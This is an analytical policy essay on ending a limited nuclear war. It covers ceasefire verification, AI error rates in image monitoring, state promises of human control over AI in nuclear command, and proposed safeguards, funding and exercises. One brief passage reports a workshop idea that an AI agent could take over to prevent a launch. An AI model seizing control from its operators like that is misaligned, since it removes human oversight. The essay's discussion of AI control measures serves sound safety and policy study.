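| A's surviving radars and drones | Launches and movements near the border | B may think the drones are looking for targets |
| Other countries' satellites | Launches, airfields and vehicles in the open | The owner can withhold or delay the pictures |
| Test-ban stations | Nuclear explosions | They reveal nothing about preparations |
| Neutral observers | Whether a bomber is unloaded or a warhead store is shut | They may take days to arrive and can't enter areas of heavy fallout |

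A third party can cut off the images that A and B depend on. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images for several days. A and B should therefore use more than one supplier, and both should receive the same pictures at the same time. The suppliers also need to prepare. The Joint Chiefs' manual says that monitoring nuclear explosions would probably mean taking sensors away from other work, and that planners should arrange this beforehand.

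The sides can make checking much easier by doing things that are hard to fake. Under the START treaty, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left them in the Arizona desert for Russia to see (Dizikes, 2019, *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*). The treaty also let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open within 12 hours. A could land its bombers at an agreed airfield and park them with their bomb bays open and empty, though this would prove nothing about any other bombers A might have elsewhere.

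### Hiding from an attack or preparing for one

Landing the bombers in one place also makes them an easy target. A would be safer with its aircraft scattered and its launchers in the woods, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Nuclear Operations* (1993) warns that an enemy might read dispersal as a sign of imminent use. It also says that any later reduction in readiness should take account of the enemy's readiness, so that the enemy gains no advantage. The Air Force doctrine of 1998 adds that sending bombers into the air could provoke an attack, even though they can be called back.

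A ceasefire should let launchers stay hidden and ban the specific steps that come before firing, such as raising a missile or moving warheads out of storage. Ordering every launcher back to base would force both sides to expose their whole reserve when they trusted each other least, and the first to comply would be in the most danger. The banned steps are harder to see than a launcher missing from its garage, so some cheating would go unnoticed at first.

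The sides could then bring forces in gradually. If A and B each landed two bombers or displayed two launchers every 12 hours, neither would ever be more than two units ahead. Displaying all 20 launchers would take five days. Each launcher could go back into hiding after its display, so the enemy would never see more than two at once. A drone could follow a launcher as it left, so the agreement should ban flights near the site for several hours afterwards to give it time to get away.

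### What AI has done so far

Software already helps people monitor ceasefires, mostly by showing them where to look. In Sudan in 2023, Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab and its partners used satellite images and NASA's automatic fire detections to document attacks during truces. In late 2025, *+972 Magazine* reported that a representative for Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing images and other intelligence, had a place at the American centre overseeing the ceasefire in Gaza. We can't tell from either case how often the software was wrong.

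Error rates are easier to find for image analysis in general. In 2017 Richard Marcum, Curt Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a model to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites. It cut the average search from 60 hours to 42 minutes, with about the same 90 percent accuracy as human analysts. Vehicles are harder to identify than those sites, which don't move and have a distinctive layout. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell to around 30 percent in snow. Newer models are probably better, but they may also do worse in conditions that were rare in their training data.

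Even a very accurate model would regularly produce false accusations. Suppose a neutral monitor checks each of B's 20 units four times a day for ten days, which makes 800 checks, and the model wrongly reports a violation in 2 percent of them. B would face about 16 accusations even if it complied fully. If the monitor reported a violation only when a second, independent sensor with the same error rate agreed, the expected number would drop to about 0.3, with a 27 percent chance of at least one.

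After nuclear explosions, the error rate would almost certainly be higher. Smoke and the loss of satellites would leave the monitor with fewer and older pictures. Roads would be full of lorries carrying refugees and supplies, and a model trained in peacetime might mistake them for a missile convoy. At an error rate of 10 percent, the same 800 checks would produce 80 false reports. The second sensor would help less, because the same unfamiliar traffic could cause errors in both.

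The monitor should therefore look again after each report, then send B the picture and ask for an explanation before telling A that B has cheated. A model would be more reliable at the display sites, where it has to recognise a bomber that B has deliberately parked in view, in an agreed place beside an agreed marker. Checking those sites also wouldn't help A find the launchers that B was keeping hidden.

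## Setting rules for AI in nuclear command

Governments are unlikely to write careful rules about software in the hours after a nuclear explosion, so A and B would fight under whatever rules they already had. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have said much less about the software that informs the decision or carries it out.

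### What governments have promised

| Date | State | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | India | Retaliation, which only civilian political leaders can authorise |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | The same actions, for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use |
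| 16 November 2024 | United States and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2024 | Russia | The decision to use nuclear weapons, which belongs to the president |

Pakistan, the seventh state, says that its National Command Authority makes the decision. The Indian and Russian texts say who is in charge but don't mention AI, so they hardly count as promises about software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop with 30 specialists, says four of the five major nuclear powers have made a political statement that humans, not machines, should control nuclear decisions. The participants found no shared understanding of what that meant in practice.

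The statement Presidents Biden and Xi made at their meeting in Lima covers only the final decision. The 2022 wording goes further, because "informing" a decision could include early warning and advice. If a faulty model convinced a president that an attack was under way, and the president then ordered a launch, this would not break the Lima promise, but it would arguably break the 2022 one.

Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it hasn't said who would order their use or whether software could play a part. North Korea's law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, which might count as a promise of human control if the standard is loose enough to include Russia. But the same law also calls for an automatic strike, and North Korea hasn't said whether officers or a machine would carry it out.

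### The position in late 2026

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, cited in Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It is a statement of policy and includes no test of whether a human was really in the loop. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have barred spending on any autonomous system able to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that gives the people applying it a lot of discretion.

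The Federation of American Scientists knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where AI could be used in nuclear command, and of no measures for comparing it with other ways of getting the same benefit. But the military is already using it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data.

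In a non-binding resolution of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not initiate decisions on nuclear use on their own.

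According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The nine included six nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it abstained, although the resolution quoted China's own promise approvingly.

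The resolution asked for more than most of these governments had promised, which helps explain why their votes look inconsistent. It covers the whole command system, while the Lima statement covers one decision. Some governments may also have objected to the demand itself. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American delegation said the new text risked leading to global rules that would centralise control of a critical technology.

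The companion resolution provided for a three-day meeting of states in 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the UN talks in Geneva dealt mostly with conventional war, though many participants insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to address AI in nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

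At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and claimed this as one of the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,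 Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The wording could matter because a future agreement that covers only very advanced systems would not cover automated retaliation, which needs no AI. A promise of human control is better than a promise about a particular technology because it covers both advanced AI and simpler automation.

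The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises also held consultations in the autumn of 2026 but have published no joint promise on AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

### A promise that may be too easy

Peter Singer, a specialist on the future of war, thinks the Lima promise was easy to make because neither leader would have considered the alternative. He argues that politicians don't let software choose a judge, so they won't let it decide whether to start a nuclear war, and that dictators are even less willing to give power away. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence, although a government might not publish a request for its most secret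 project.

Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official, likewise calls the promise "low-hanging fruit" in an essay that New Paradigms Forum republished in April 2026. But he admits that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a counterexample. Singer is probably right about a secure superpower in peacetime, but a state as vulnerable as B has more reason to automate.

Ford also expects that governments might abandon the Lima promise once an all-out nuclear war had begun. Each side would then be trying to destroy the other's remaining weapons before they could be fired, and speed would matter more than judging what the enemy wanted. He compares this to a warship that switches its close-range guns to automatic when several missiles are approaching. Letting AI run such a campaign would break the promise, but Ford suspects that leaders wouldn't care much "if the world were already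 burning".

That argument is reasonable only if somebody can tell when the war has become all-out, which is very hard to do while fighting it. Suppose A's rule is to hand targeting over to software once B has fired ten weapons. B fires its tenth, and a few minutes later B's leader offers a ceasefire. By then the software is searching for B's launchers, and every one it destroys gives B's crews another reason to fire the rest. A would have given up human control when it most needed someone who could stop the attacks. Any promise should therefore explicitly continue to apply after nuclear use. The American wording of October 2022 comes closest, because it covers decisions to terminate as well as to initiate.

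### What the promise leaves out

A second group of critics thinks the promise applies to the wrong part of the system. AI already helps with intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, so it can affect a nuclear decision without making one. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams asks what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

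Conventional war suggests how a rule requiring human control could be met with little human judgment. Ford cites a report that an operator using the Pentagon's Maven system could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. A person still approves every target, which technically satisfies the rule, but another report described operators clicking "accept" over and over. Ford says he can't judge from outside whether these concerns are justified.

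*Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a related warning from Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament adviser. Governments already have to work out what other countries intend, and if they rely on AI, they will also have to track how complicated software is behaving. A's staff could easily mistake one problem for the other. If a model suddenly rates B as more threatening, B may have changed its plans, or the model may have received bad data.

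This criticism is stronger than Singer's because it describes something that is already happening. It also matters more after nuclear weapons have been used, when staff are tired, some sensors are gone, and a model's summary may be the only one available in time. Singer partly agrees, since he thinks AI makes nuclear war more likely by misleading people and by guiding new missiles that evade early detection, which leaves leaders less time to decide.

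### The case for allowing AI in

Strict rules could also block useful applications of AI. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but that its limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use subtly and without warning.

Ford believes an American president under attack would have a limited set of prepared strike options and only minutes to ask for changes. If the president wanted to spare some targets, planners might not be able to work out a new option in time. AI could estimate the military effect and civilian deaths of an alternative much faster. Ford considers whether the president would do better than he does today a more useful test than whether the software is perfect.

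AI that revises strike plans could help to end a war. Suppose A's leader wants to remove every target within 20 kilometres of B's main bunker from the strike plan, so that B's leader survives to order a halt. Software could list the affected targets and redraw the plan. Because a planner could check the result against a map, this is a much safer use of AI than judging whether B wants peace. It would still be dangerous if it made a nuclear reply seem less destructive than it would be.

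Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop made a similar distinction. They worried little about using AI for maintenance and logistics, or about results that people could check without time pressure. They worried most about planning, targeting and advice on decisions. They also noted that much of the American system is too old for AI to be added quickly, so there is still time to write rules.

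### Closing some functions to AI

The Federation of American Scientists recommends confining AI to certain parts of the system and keeping it out of the most sensitive ones, such as launch authority. A might sensibly also bar AI from confirming that an attack is real and from authenticating a launch order. A could set different rules for stopping a launch than for firing. Someone at the federation's workshop raised the idea that an AI agent could take over and prevent a launch. A could use much simpler software that rejects any launch order dated after the ceasefire. But an enemy who broke into it could disarm A's whole force, so the crews would need an override that required two people.

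The main objection to a list is that nobody can check whether countries comply with it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspections have relied on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent test for AI. Even if B showed A all its code, B could install different code later.

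Hardware would be easier to check than code. An inspector could see that a launcher won't fire until two people turn two switches, and that no cable bypasses the switches. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors get that close, but a state could at least build its launchers this way and say so. A rule built into hardware would also be the most likely to last after the first nuclear use, because a leader can cancel a written rule immediately, but engineers would need time to rewire scattered launchers.

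### Tests before use

The Federation of American Scientists wants each proposed use of AI to be judged by explicit measures and compared with solutions that don't use AI. A change in doctrine, for instance, might give a president more time than a faster model would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study for the US State Department, covers both technical ways to make AI safer and confidence-building measures, which are steps to reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. Two rivals could show some compliance by exchanging their testing methods while keeping the results secret.

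Showing that a warning model rarely fails takes many tests. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 cases still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. So 3,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A government could run that many simulations, but the results would mean little if the simulations weren't much like a war. Developers also update models often, and each update could make earlier results unreliable.

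Testing a model would help after the first explosions only if the tests had covered conditions such as missing radars, contradictory reports and roads full of refugees. A could also approve a model only for the conditions it was tested in. If a model normally uses four radars and has passed tests with as few as three, A's staff should switch it off when only two are left. Without a rule like this, officers may keep using a model far outside its tested conditions because its screen looks the same as before.

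### A second source of evidence

American warning officers already compare two kinds of sensor before they treat an attack as real. Agahi, writing about AI in early warning, wanted people to check the intelligence behind an AI assessment as well. Together, these checks suggest two rules. No nuclear decision should rest on a single AI model, and at least one source of evidence should reach the leader without passing through AI.

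The last part matters because a shared model can make two sensors fail together. Suppose A has two sensors that each give a false alarm on 5 percent of quiet days. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 400 days. Now suppose A runs both through one model, which itself produces a false attack warning on both screens on 2 percent of quiet days. Both screens will then show a false alarm about once in 45 days, roughly nine times as often, and officers may trust the alarms more because both screens show the same warning.

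This rule works whether or not the model performs well. A government could demonstrate it in an exercise or describe its procedures to a rival, though it probably wouldn't reveal which sensors it used. An enemy could destroy one source and leave the government unable to confirm a real attack, so the rule should tell leaders to wait when they have only one source, rather than forbid them from ever responding. Of all these rules, this one would probably help most after the first nuclear use, because false alarms are common then and a mistaken reply could end any chance of a ceasefire.

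### Records of AI advice

Shanahan worried that a leader might act on a briefing without learning that a language model had helped to write it. The obvious remedy is to label such material and keep a record of which model produced it, what staff asked the model, and which reports it used. In its 2020 AI principles, the Pentagon already asked for systems to be "traceable", with methods and documents that officials could audit, so extending this to advice would be a modest step.

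Auditors inside the government could check the records, but a rival would have to trust that they existed. Officials who expected to have to defend their questions later might also avoid writing them down, or move the conversation to a private phone. They also wouldn't want to fill in forms during a missile attack, so the software would have to keep the record automatically.

Records can be useful during a nuclear war. If A's staff discover that a model has been misreading B's radio traffic since Tuesday, they can use the records to find every briefing that relied on those misreadings and warn the leader. After a mistaken strike, A could show part of the record to a neutral government as evidence that the strike was an error. B might suspect a forgery, but a detailed record that A had digitally signed at the time would be harder to fake. A paper copy would also survive a power cut.

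### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines how its own nuclear weapons might go off or be fired by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States ran one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews regularly and to cover AI in them. Williams argues that older reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer be true, for example that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it.

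A state can start one of these reviews without a rival's agreement, which is a big advantage over a treaty. It can examine its own system in secret and then publish a short account of what the review covered. Russia and China could do the same without admitting American inspectors. But the secrecy is also the main weakness, because rivals can't tell whether a review was serious. Reviews also go out of date, so one finished in January might not cover a model that analysts started using in June.

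Nobody will hold a fail-safe review during a nuclear war, so a review can only help by fixing problems beforehand. Reviewers usually ask how a weapon might fire when nobody wanted it to. They should ask the same question about the hours after a ceasefire, when a crew that missed the halt order could still be acting on an earlier order that was legal when it was given. They could also switch off each AI tool in an exercise to see whether staff can still send the halt order.

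### A moratorium on high-risk models

The strictest proposal comes from *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a European Leadership Network study of the five recognised nuclear powers. The study warns that fear of falling behind could lead these states to race to install AI whose reliability nobody has verified. It recommends halting the use of high-risk models in nuclear command until states agree on a full framework for judging the risks. For less risky models, it suggests official talks on human control while outside experts discuss practical ways to ensure it.

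A moratorium would be about as hard to verify as a list of functions closed to AI. Spending records or leaks might expose some cheating, but a secret programme could easily go unnoticed. States would also have to agree on which models are high-risk. A language model that drafts an intelligence summary may look harmless, but a president could end up reading its summary. If the framework takes ten years to negotiate, a government that believes AI would reduce its false alarms may not wait.

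Even so, a temporary ban makes more sense here than for most technologies, because states would lose little by waiting. They have run nuclear command for decades without language models. Waiting would also let them learn from mistakes in less dangerous uses. A government may find it hard to go back once it has retrained its staff around a model.

War would put the moratorium under the most strain. After the first explosions, A's generals may want to install any model that seems able to find B's launchers, even one they had rejected a month earlier. A narrower rule might be more likely to last. During a war, it would ban adding new models to nuclear command or giving existing ones new tasks, but engineers could still repair security flaws. The generals would object that the rule denied them a possible advantage, but it would also keep them from discovering a new system's mistakes while B still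 had 20 launch units.

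## Preparing in peacetime to stop a nuclear war

A and B could stop their war much more easily if they had prepared beforehand. Cancellation codes, a law on who may accept a ceasefire and a hotline that works after nuclear explosions can all take years to arrange. Foundations spend very little on this kind of preparation, and some people think spending more would be dangerous.

### The case for spending more

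People who work on nuclear risk sometimes divide it into "left of boom" and "right of boom", meaning before and after the first nuclear explosion. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* used a database of foundation grants on nuclear issues to estimate that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to right-of-boom work. The estimate counts doubtful cases as right-of-boom work, so the true share is probably lower.

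Even less money went to ending a war. The listed grants add up to about $16.7 million, and roughly three-quarters of that paid for research on the effects of nuclear war or on producing food afterwards. Of the grants identified with confidence, only two dealt with controlling a war or its command systems. One provided $400,000 for research on escalation, and the other $600,000 to develop an international code of conduct for nuclear command.

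James Acton told Founders Pledge that the left and the right both have reasons to avoid the subject. People on the left worry that admitting a nuclear war might be controllable will help the case for new low-yield weapons, while those on the right worry about looking like Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film.

Governments have also neglected the question of how to end a nuclear war. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, repeats Bracken's story about a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which Herman Kahn claimed that he and his colleagues were the world experts on the subject. When an official challenged him, Kahn replied that he had assigned two junior people to it for a couple of days the week before, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

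Founders Pledge argues for spending more because the worst wars would be so deadly. A war that killed a billion people would be 10,000 times as deadly as a terrorist attack that killed 100,000, so it argues that donors should care most about preventing the largest wars. But nobody can measure which projects do that best, because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. Founders Pledge therefore advises donors to look for work that others have neglected for bad reasons, since good, inexpensive projects are more likely to remain there. It also recommends paying for some measures that would help if prevention failed, which Ruhl called "the seatbelts and airbags of the nuclear world" on the podcast 80k After Hours.

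Small grants can also change what governments do. In the early 1990s, two foundations paid for research that helped persuade Congress to fund the securing and dismantling of Soviet weapons. Ruhl estimates that the foundations spent $5–10 million and that the American government later spent more than $5 billion. Even if the foundations deserve only a tenth of the credit, each dollar they gave led to about $50 of government money. But this is one of the field's great successes, so a typical grant probably does much less.

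### What the money might achieve

Ruhl also made a rough estimate of the cost-effectiveness of all charitable spending on nuclear risk. It doesn't show whether work on ending wars is more or less cost-effective than the rest. He assumed that doubling the $32.1 million that foundations gave in 2021 would cut the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 1 percent of its current level. He based the risk on public forecasts from the website Metaculus, with separate figures for a war that killed 10 percent of a world population of 9 billion and one that killed 95 percent.

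Ruhl calls the 1 percent figure "highly subjective" and says the whole calculation depends on it. Suppose the chance of a war that kills 900 million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, or 900,000 expected deaths a year. Cutting that risk by 1 percent would save 9,000 lives for $32.1 million, or about $3,600 each. Ruhl's figure for the Against Malaria Foundation, which many donors use as a benchmark, is $3,845. But if the extra money cut the risk by only 0.1 percent, each life would cost about $36,000, and we have no good evidence for either percentage.

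Other estimates are just as unstable. CEARCH, a group that compares charitable causes, estimated that work towards abolishing nuclear weapons would be 40 percent as cost-effective as the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. It estimated that another approach would be at least ten times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity. It expected that figure to fall with further research, partly because options that look best in a rough comparison often owe some of their lead to chance errors in their favour.

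When Ruhl posted Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* on the EA Forum, a website about effective giving, one commenter doubted that work on the aftermath is neglected, because governments would spend enormous sums on it once a war began. If the chance of a global nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year and governments would then spend $1 trillion, the expected spending is $1 billion a year. Even if money spent on the aftermath does 30 times as much good before a war as during one, that $1 billion is worth about $33 million spent beforehand, close to the $30 million a year that charities spend on prevention.

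Ruhl replied that many nuclear wars would move too fast for new money to help, and that foundations might have no money left if financial markets collapsed. Another commenter thought that 30 was far too low, because some things couldn't be bought at any price after the war had started. This seems right for most of the measures that would help A and B. Their governments could buy grain during a war, but they wouldn't have time to design and test a new hotline.

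The first commenter also questioned the focus on the largest wars. Among past wars, the chance of a war falls faster than its death toll rises, so on a simple model, wars 1,000 times as deadly deserve only about 0.002 percent as much spending. But that pattern comes from conventional wars, which take years to kill millions of people, while nuclear states could do it in an hour. Past wars may therefore be a poor guide to nuclear ones.

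A more serious problem is that donors may not be able to influence how a nuclear war ends. Once a war has begun, a few leaders will make the decisions under extreme pressure, and they are unlikely to seek advice from think tanks. Donors can affect only what is in place beforehand, such as written plans and officials who have practised using them.

Funding is still scarce. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists escalation control and conflict termination among "other areas" it will consider, after its two main priorities. A consortium that Longview helped found received nearly 500 applications in its first round. It judged $68 million worth of proposals promising but had $5.4 million to give.

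### Whether planning makes war more likely

The main objection to this work is that planning to end a nuclear war could make one more likely. A leader who believes that a war can be stopped after two explosions may be more willing to risk the first. An enemy may also take the plans as a sign that this leader would negotiate rather than retaliate, and so be less afraid to attack.

There is some evidence for this. Founders Pledge cites a 2019 study by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who found that Chinese experts don't believe anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. In their view, this belief discourages China's leaders from even a limited nuclear strike. An American programme that persuaded those experts otherwise might remove a useful restraint. Chinese leaders object to hotlines on similar grounds.

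The usual argument for planning how to stop a nuclear war is that deterrence can fail whatever a government plans. Cimbala points out that an enemy may be determined to attack regardless of what the defender does, and that many attackers have started wars because they doubted the other side's resolve. A war could also begin with a false alarm or a rogue commander. In those cases, having no plan for stopping wouldn't have prevented the war but would make it harder to end.

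Planning might make escalation less likely but a first strike more likely, so the size of each effect matters. Suppose the chance of a first nuclear strike is 1 percent a year, and half of such strikes would lead to all-out war. If planning cut that share to 40 percent without affecting the chance of a first strike, the yearly chance of all-out war would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Planning would make all-out war more likely only if it raised the chance of a first strike above 1.25 percent. But if planning cut the share only to 48 percent, a rise in the chance of a first strike from 1 to about 1.04 percent would cancel the benefit.

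Nobody has measured either effect. The best historical evidence may be the Proud Prophet war game of 1983, which Bracken credits with making American officials warier of limited nuclear war. Officials who practise ending a nuclear war may learn mainly how badly it could go. But Proud Prophet is only one case, and it ended in disaster. A game that ended in a neat ceasefire might have made the officials more confident.

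The objection also applies much more to some preparations than to others. New low-yield weapons give a leader more ways to start a limited nuclear war. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, denied that such weapons were for "nuclear war-fighting" and claimed that they would raise the threshold for nuclear use, but rivals may not believe that. By contrast, a secure cancellation code or a law on succession does nothing to help a country win, so it seems unlikely to tempt anyone to attack.

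Civil defence is a more difficult case. Shelters might encourage a leader to take risks, but Founders Pledge argues that they could also deter an attacker by making the effects of its weapons less certain. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that uncertainty usually makes war more likely, because each side can underestimate the other's will to fight. These are different kinds of uncertainty, and shelters could increase both.

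### Plans and exercises

Most of the preparations that would help to end a war exist only in part, at least in public.

| Preparation | What exists | What people have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Written plans for ending a war | General American policy to end any war with as little damage as possible | Detailed plans for a halt, with terms and messages drafted in advance |
| Exercises that continue past first use | Occasional war games | Regular exercises that run until a ceasefire holds |
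| Leaders who take part | A few cases, such as the American defence secretary in 1983 | Regular practice for leaders and their successors |
| Talks between rivals on limited war | Unofficial meetings of experts and former officials | Official talks |
| Promises not to attack command systems | No public agreement | A code of conduct, or informal understandings about cyberattacks |
| More time to decide | American bombers off daily alert since 1991 | Missiles off prompt launch, and plans that assume a delay before retaliation |

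A useful plan would name the people who can agree to a ceasefire, list the enemy command sites to spare, set the order in which forces stand down, and include draft messages to the enemy. Planners can write all this without knowing what the war will be about if they leave the political terms blank. The plan would need regular updates, because a list of commanders with authority to fire could be wrong within months.

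Exercises would show whether the plan for stopping a nuclear war works, but the large ones mostly practise other tasks. U.S. Strategic Command (2025) said that Global Thunder, its annual command exercise, was meant to improve readiness, reassure allies and demonstrate the command's ability to fight. Rostampour (2025), in *NATO, Russia Conduct Nuclear Exercises Amid Rising Tensions*, reports that NATO's exercise the same month focused on securing nuclear weapons and preparing them for possible use. According to Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, a list of research questions from an American missile wing, many exercises end once nuclear fighting starts, or the organisers step in to keep it from starting.

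This may be changing. In Defense One's *Air Force braces for new nuclear-war scenarios* (2024), General Gebara described plans for a tabletop exercise on questions such as how American forces would react to a low-yield explosion in Europe. The Center for Global Security Research ran a game in which Russia invades a Baltic state and uses a few nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. At the same time in the game, North Korea secretly uses biological weapons and sets off a nuclear explosion as a warning. The players had to consider which choices would end the war and lead to a lasting peace.

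An exercise for A could begin an hour after B's second strike and last three days. The organisers would cut some communications, have one crew miss the halt order, and simulate a stray missile launch after the ceasefire. The exercise would end only when all 20 of A's crews had confirmed the halt order. It would be more tedious than an exercise about launching, but it would probably expose more problems.

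Staff officers can practise sending a halt order by themselves, but A's leader needs to be the one who practises accepting a bad settlement for the country. The people next in line need to practise this too, because one of them may have to end the war. Leaders have good reasons not to take part. They are busy, and if B learned that A's president had given up a province in an exercise, it might demand that province in a real war. Small games with no written record of the leader's choices would reduce that danger.

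### Talks and promises between rivals

Rivals can also discuss limited war before they fight one. Most such talks are unofficial and bring experts together with current, former or likely future officials. Founders Pledge estimates that foundations give only $1–4 million a year to unofficial dialogues involving the United States, on all subjects. In 2023 Ruhl knew of only one unofficial dialogue devoted to nuclear issues between the United States and China. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), the fund has since given $250,000 to the Pacific Forum, a research institute, to start one that also includes Russia and covers escalation and weaknesses in command systems.

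Such talks could show each side what the other would take as a signal to stop. If B's experts had explained which strikes their leader would see as an attempt to kill him, A's planners could have taken those targets off their list. The main weakness is that the participants may have no influence in a war. They might also lie, or repeat an official position that their government would drop under pressure.

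A promise not to attack command systems would go further. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a partial precedent. It bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and fuel plants, and they exchange lists of the sites every January, but it does not cover command posts. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, barred each side from interfering with the satellites that checked compliance, but it expired in February 2026.

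The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* suggests at least informal understandings with Russia and other nuclear states to reduce cyber threats to warning and command systems. Compliance would be hard to verify. If one state finds another's software inside its command network, it can't easily tell whether the software is there for spying or to prepare an attack. A promise to stay out of the network altogether would be clearer, but intelligence agencies would strongly oppose it.

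A promise not to attack certain sites physically would be easier to monitor, because an explosion at a bunker is visible to everyone. A and B could each name one bunker and two communication links, and agree to keep launchers and other military targets away from them. Either side could break the promise within minutes in a war. Its main value would be that planners on both sides would take those sites off their routine target lists, so attacking them would require a deliberate decision.

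### More time to decide

A leader who has to respond within minutes has little chance of ending a war. Brown and Lewis cite an estimate that an American president would have at most 12 minutes to decide how to respond to a Russian missile attack. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both campaigned on taking missiles off "hair-trigger" alert but kept them on alert once in office. Strategic Command rejects the term "hair-trigger" because it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that a launch requires.

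Engineers could slow down a launch by pinning open a safety switch in each silo so that outside launch signals can't reach the missile, piling several metres of soil over the silo, or storing the warheads elsewhere. A mistaken order would then take hours or days to carry out, which would leave time to cancel it.

The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review concluded that if both sides started to reverse these steps in a crisis, one might attack before the other had finished. Suppose A and B each keep all their warheads in storage and can make one launch unit ready every hour. If A starts six hours before B notices, A will have six units ready while B has none. If B keeps its warheads in only three or four depots, A could destroy every depot before B could respond. B knows this, so it may start to arm at the first rumour that A is arming, which gives A a reason to do the same.

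NTI proposes a way round this for the United States and Russia. Each would keep a few hundred warheads ready for prompt launch, a larger group that would take days or weeks to prepare, and the rest in deeper storage. With enough hidden weapons always ready to retaliate, neither side would gain much by preparing the others first. In the same way, if B kept five well-hidden units on alert, six ready units would no longer be enough for A to attack safely. But those five could still fire by mistake.

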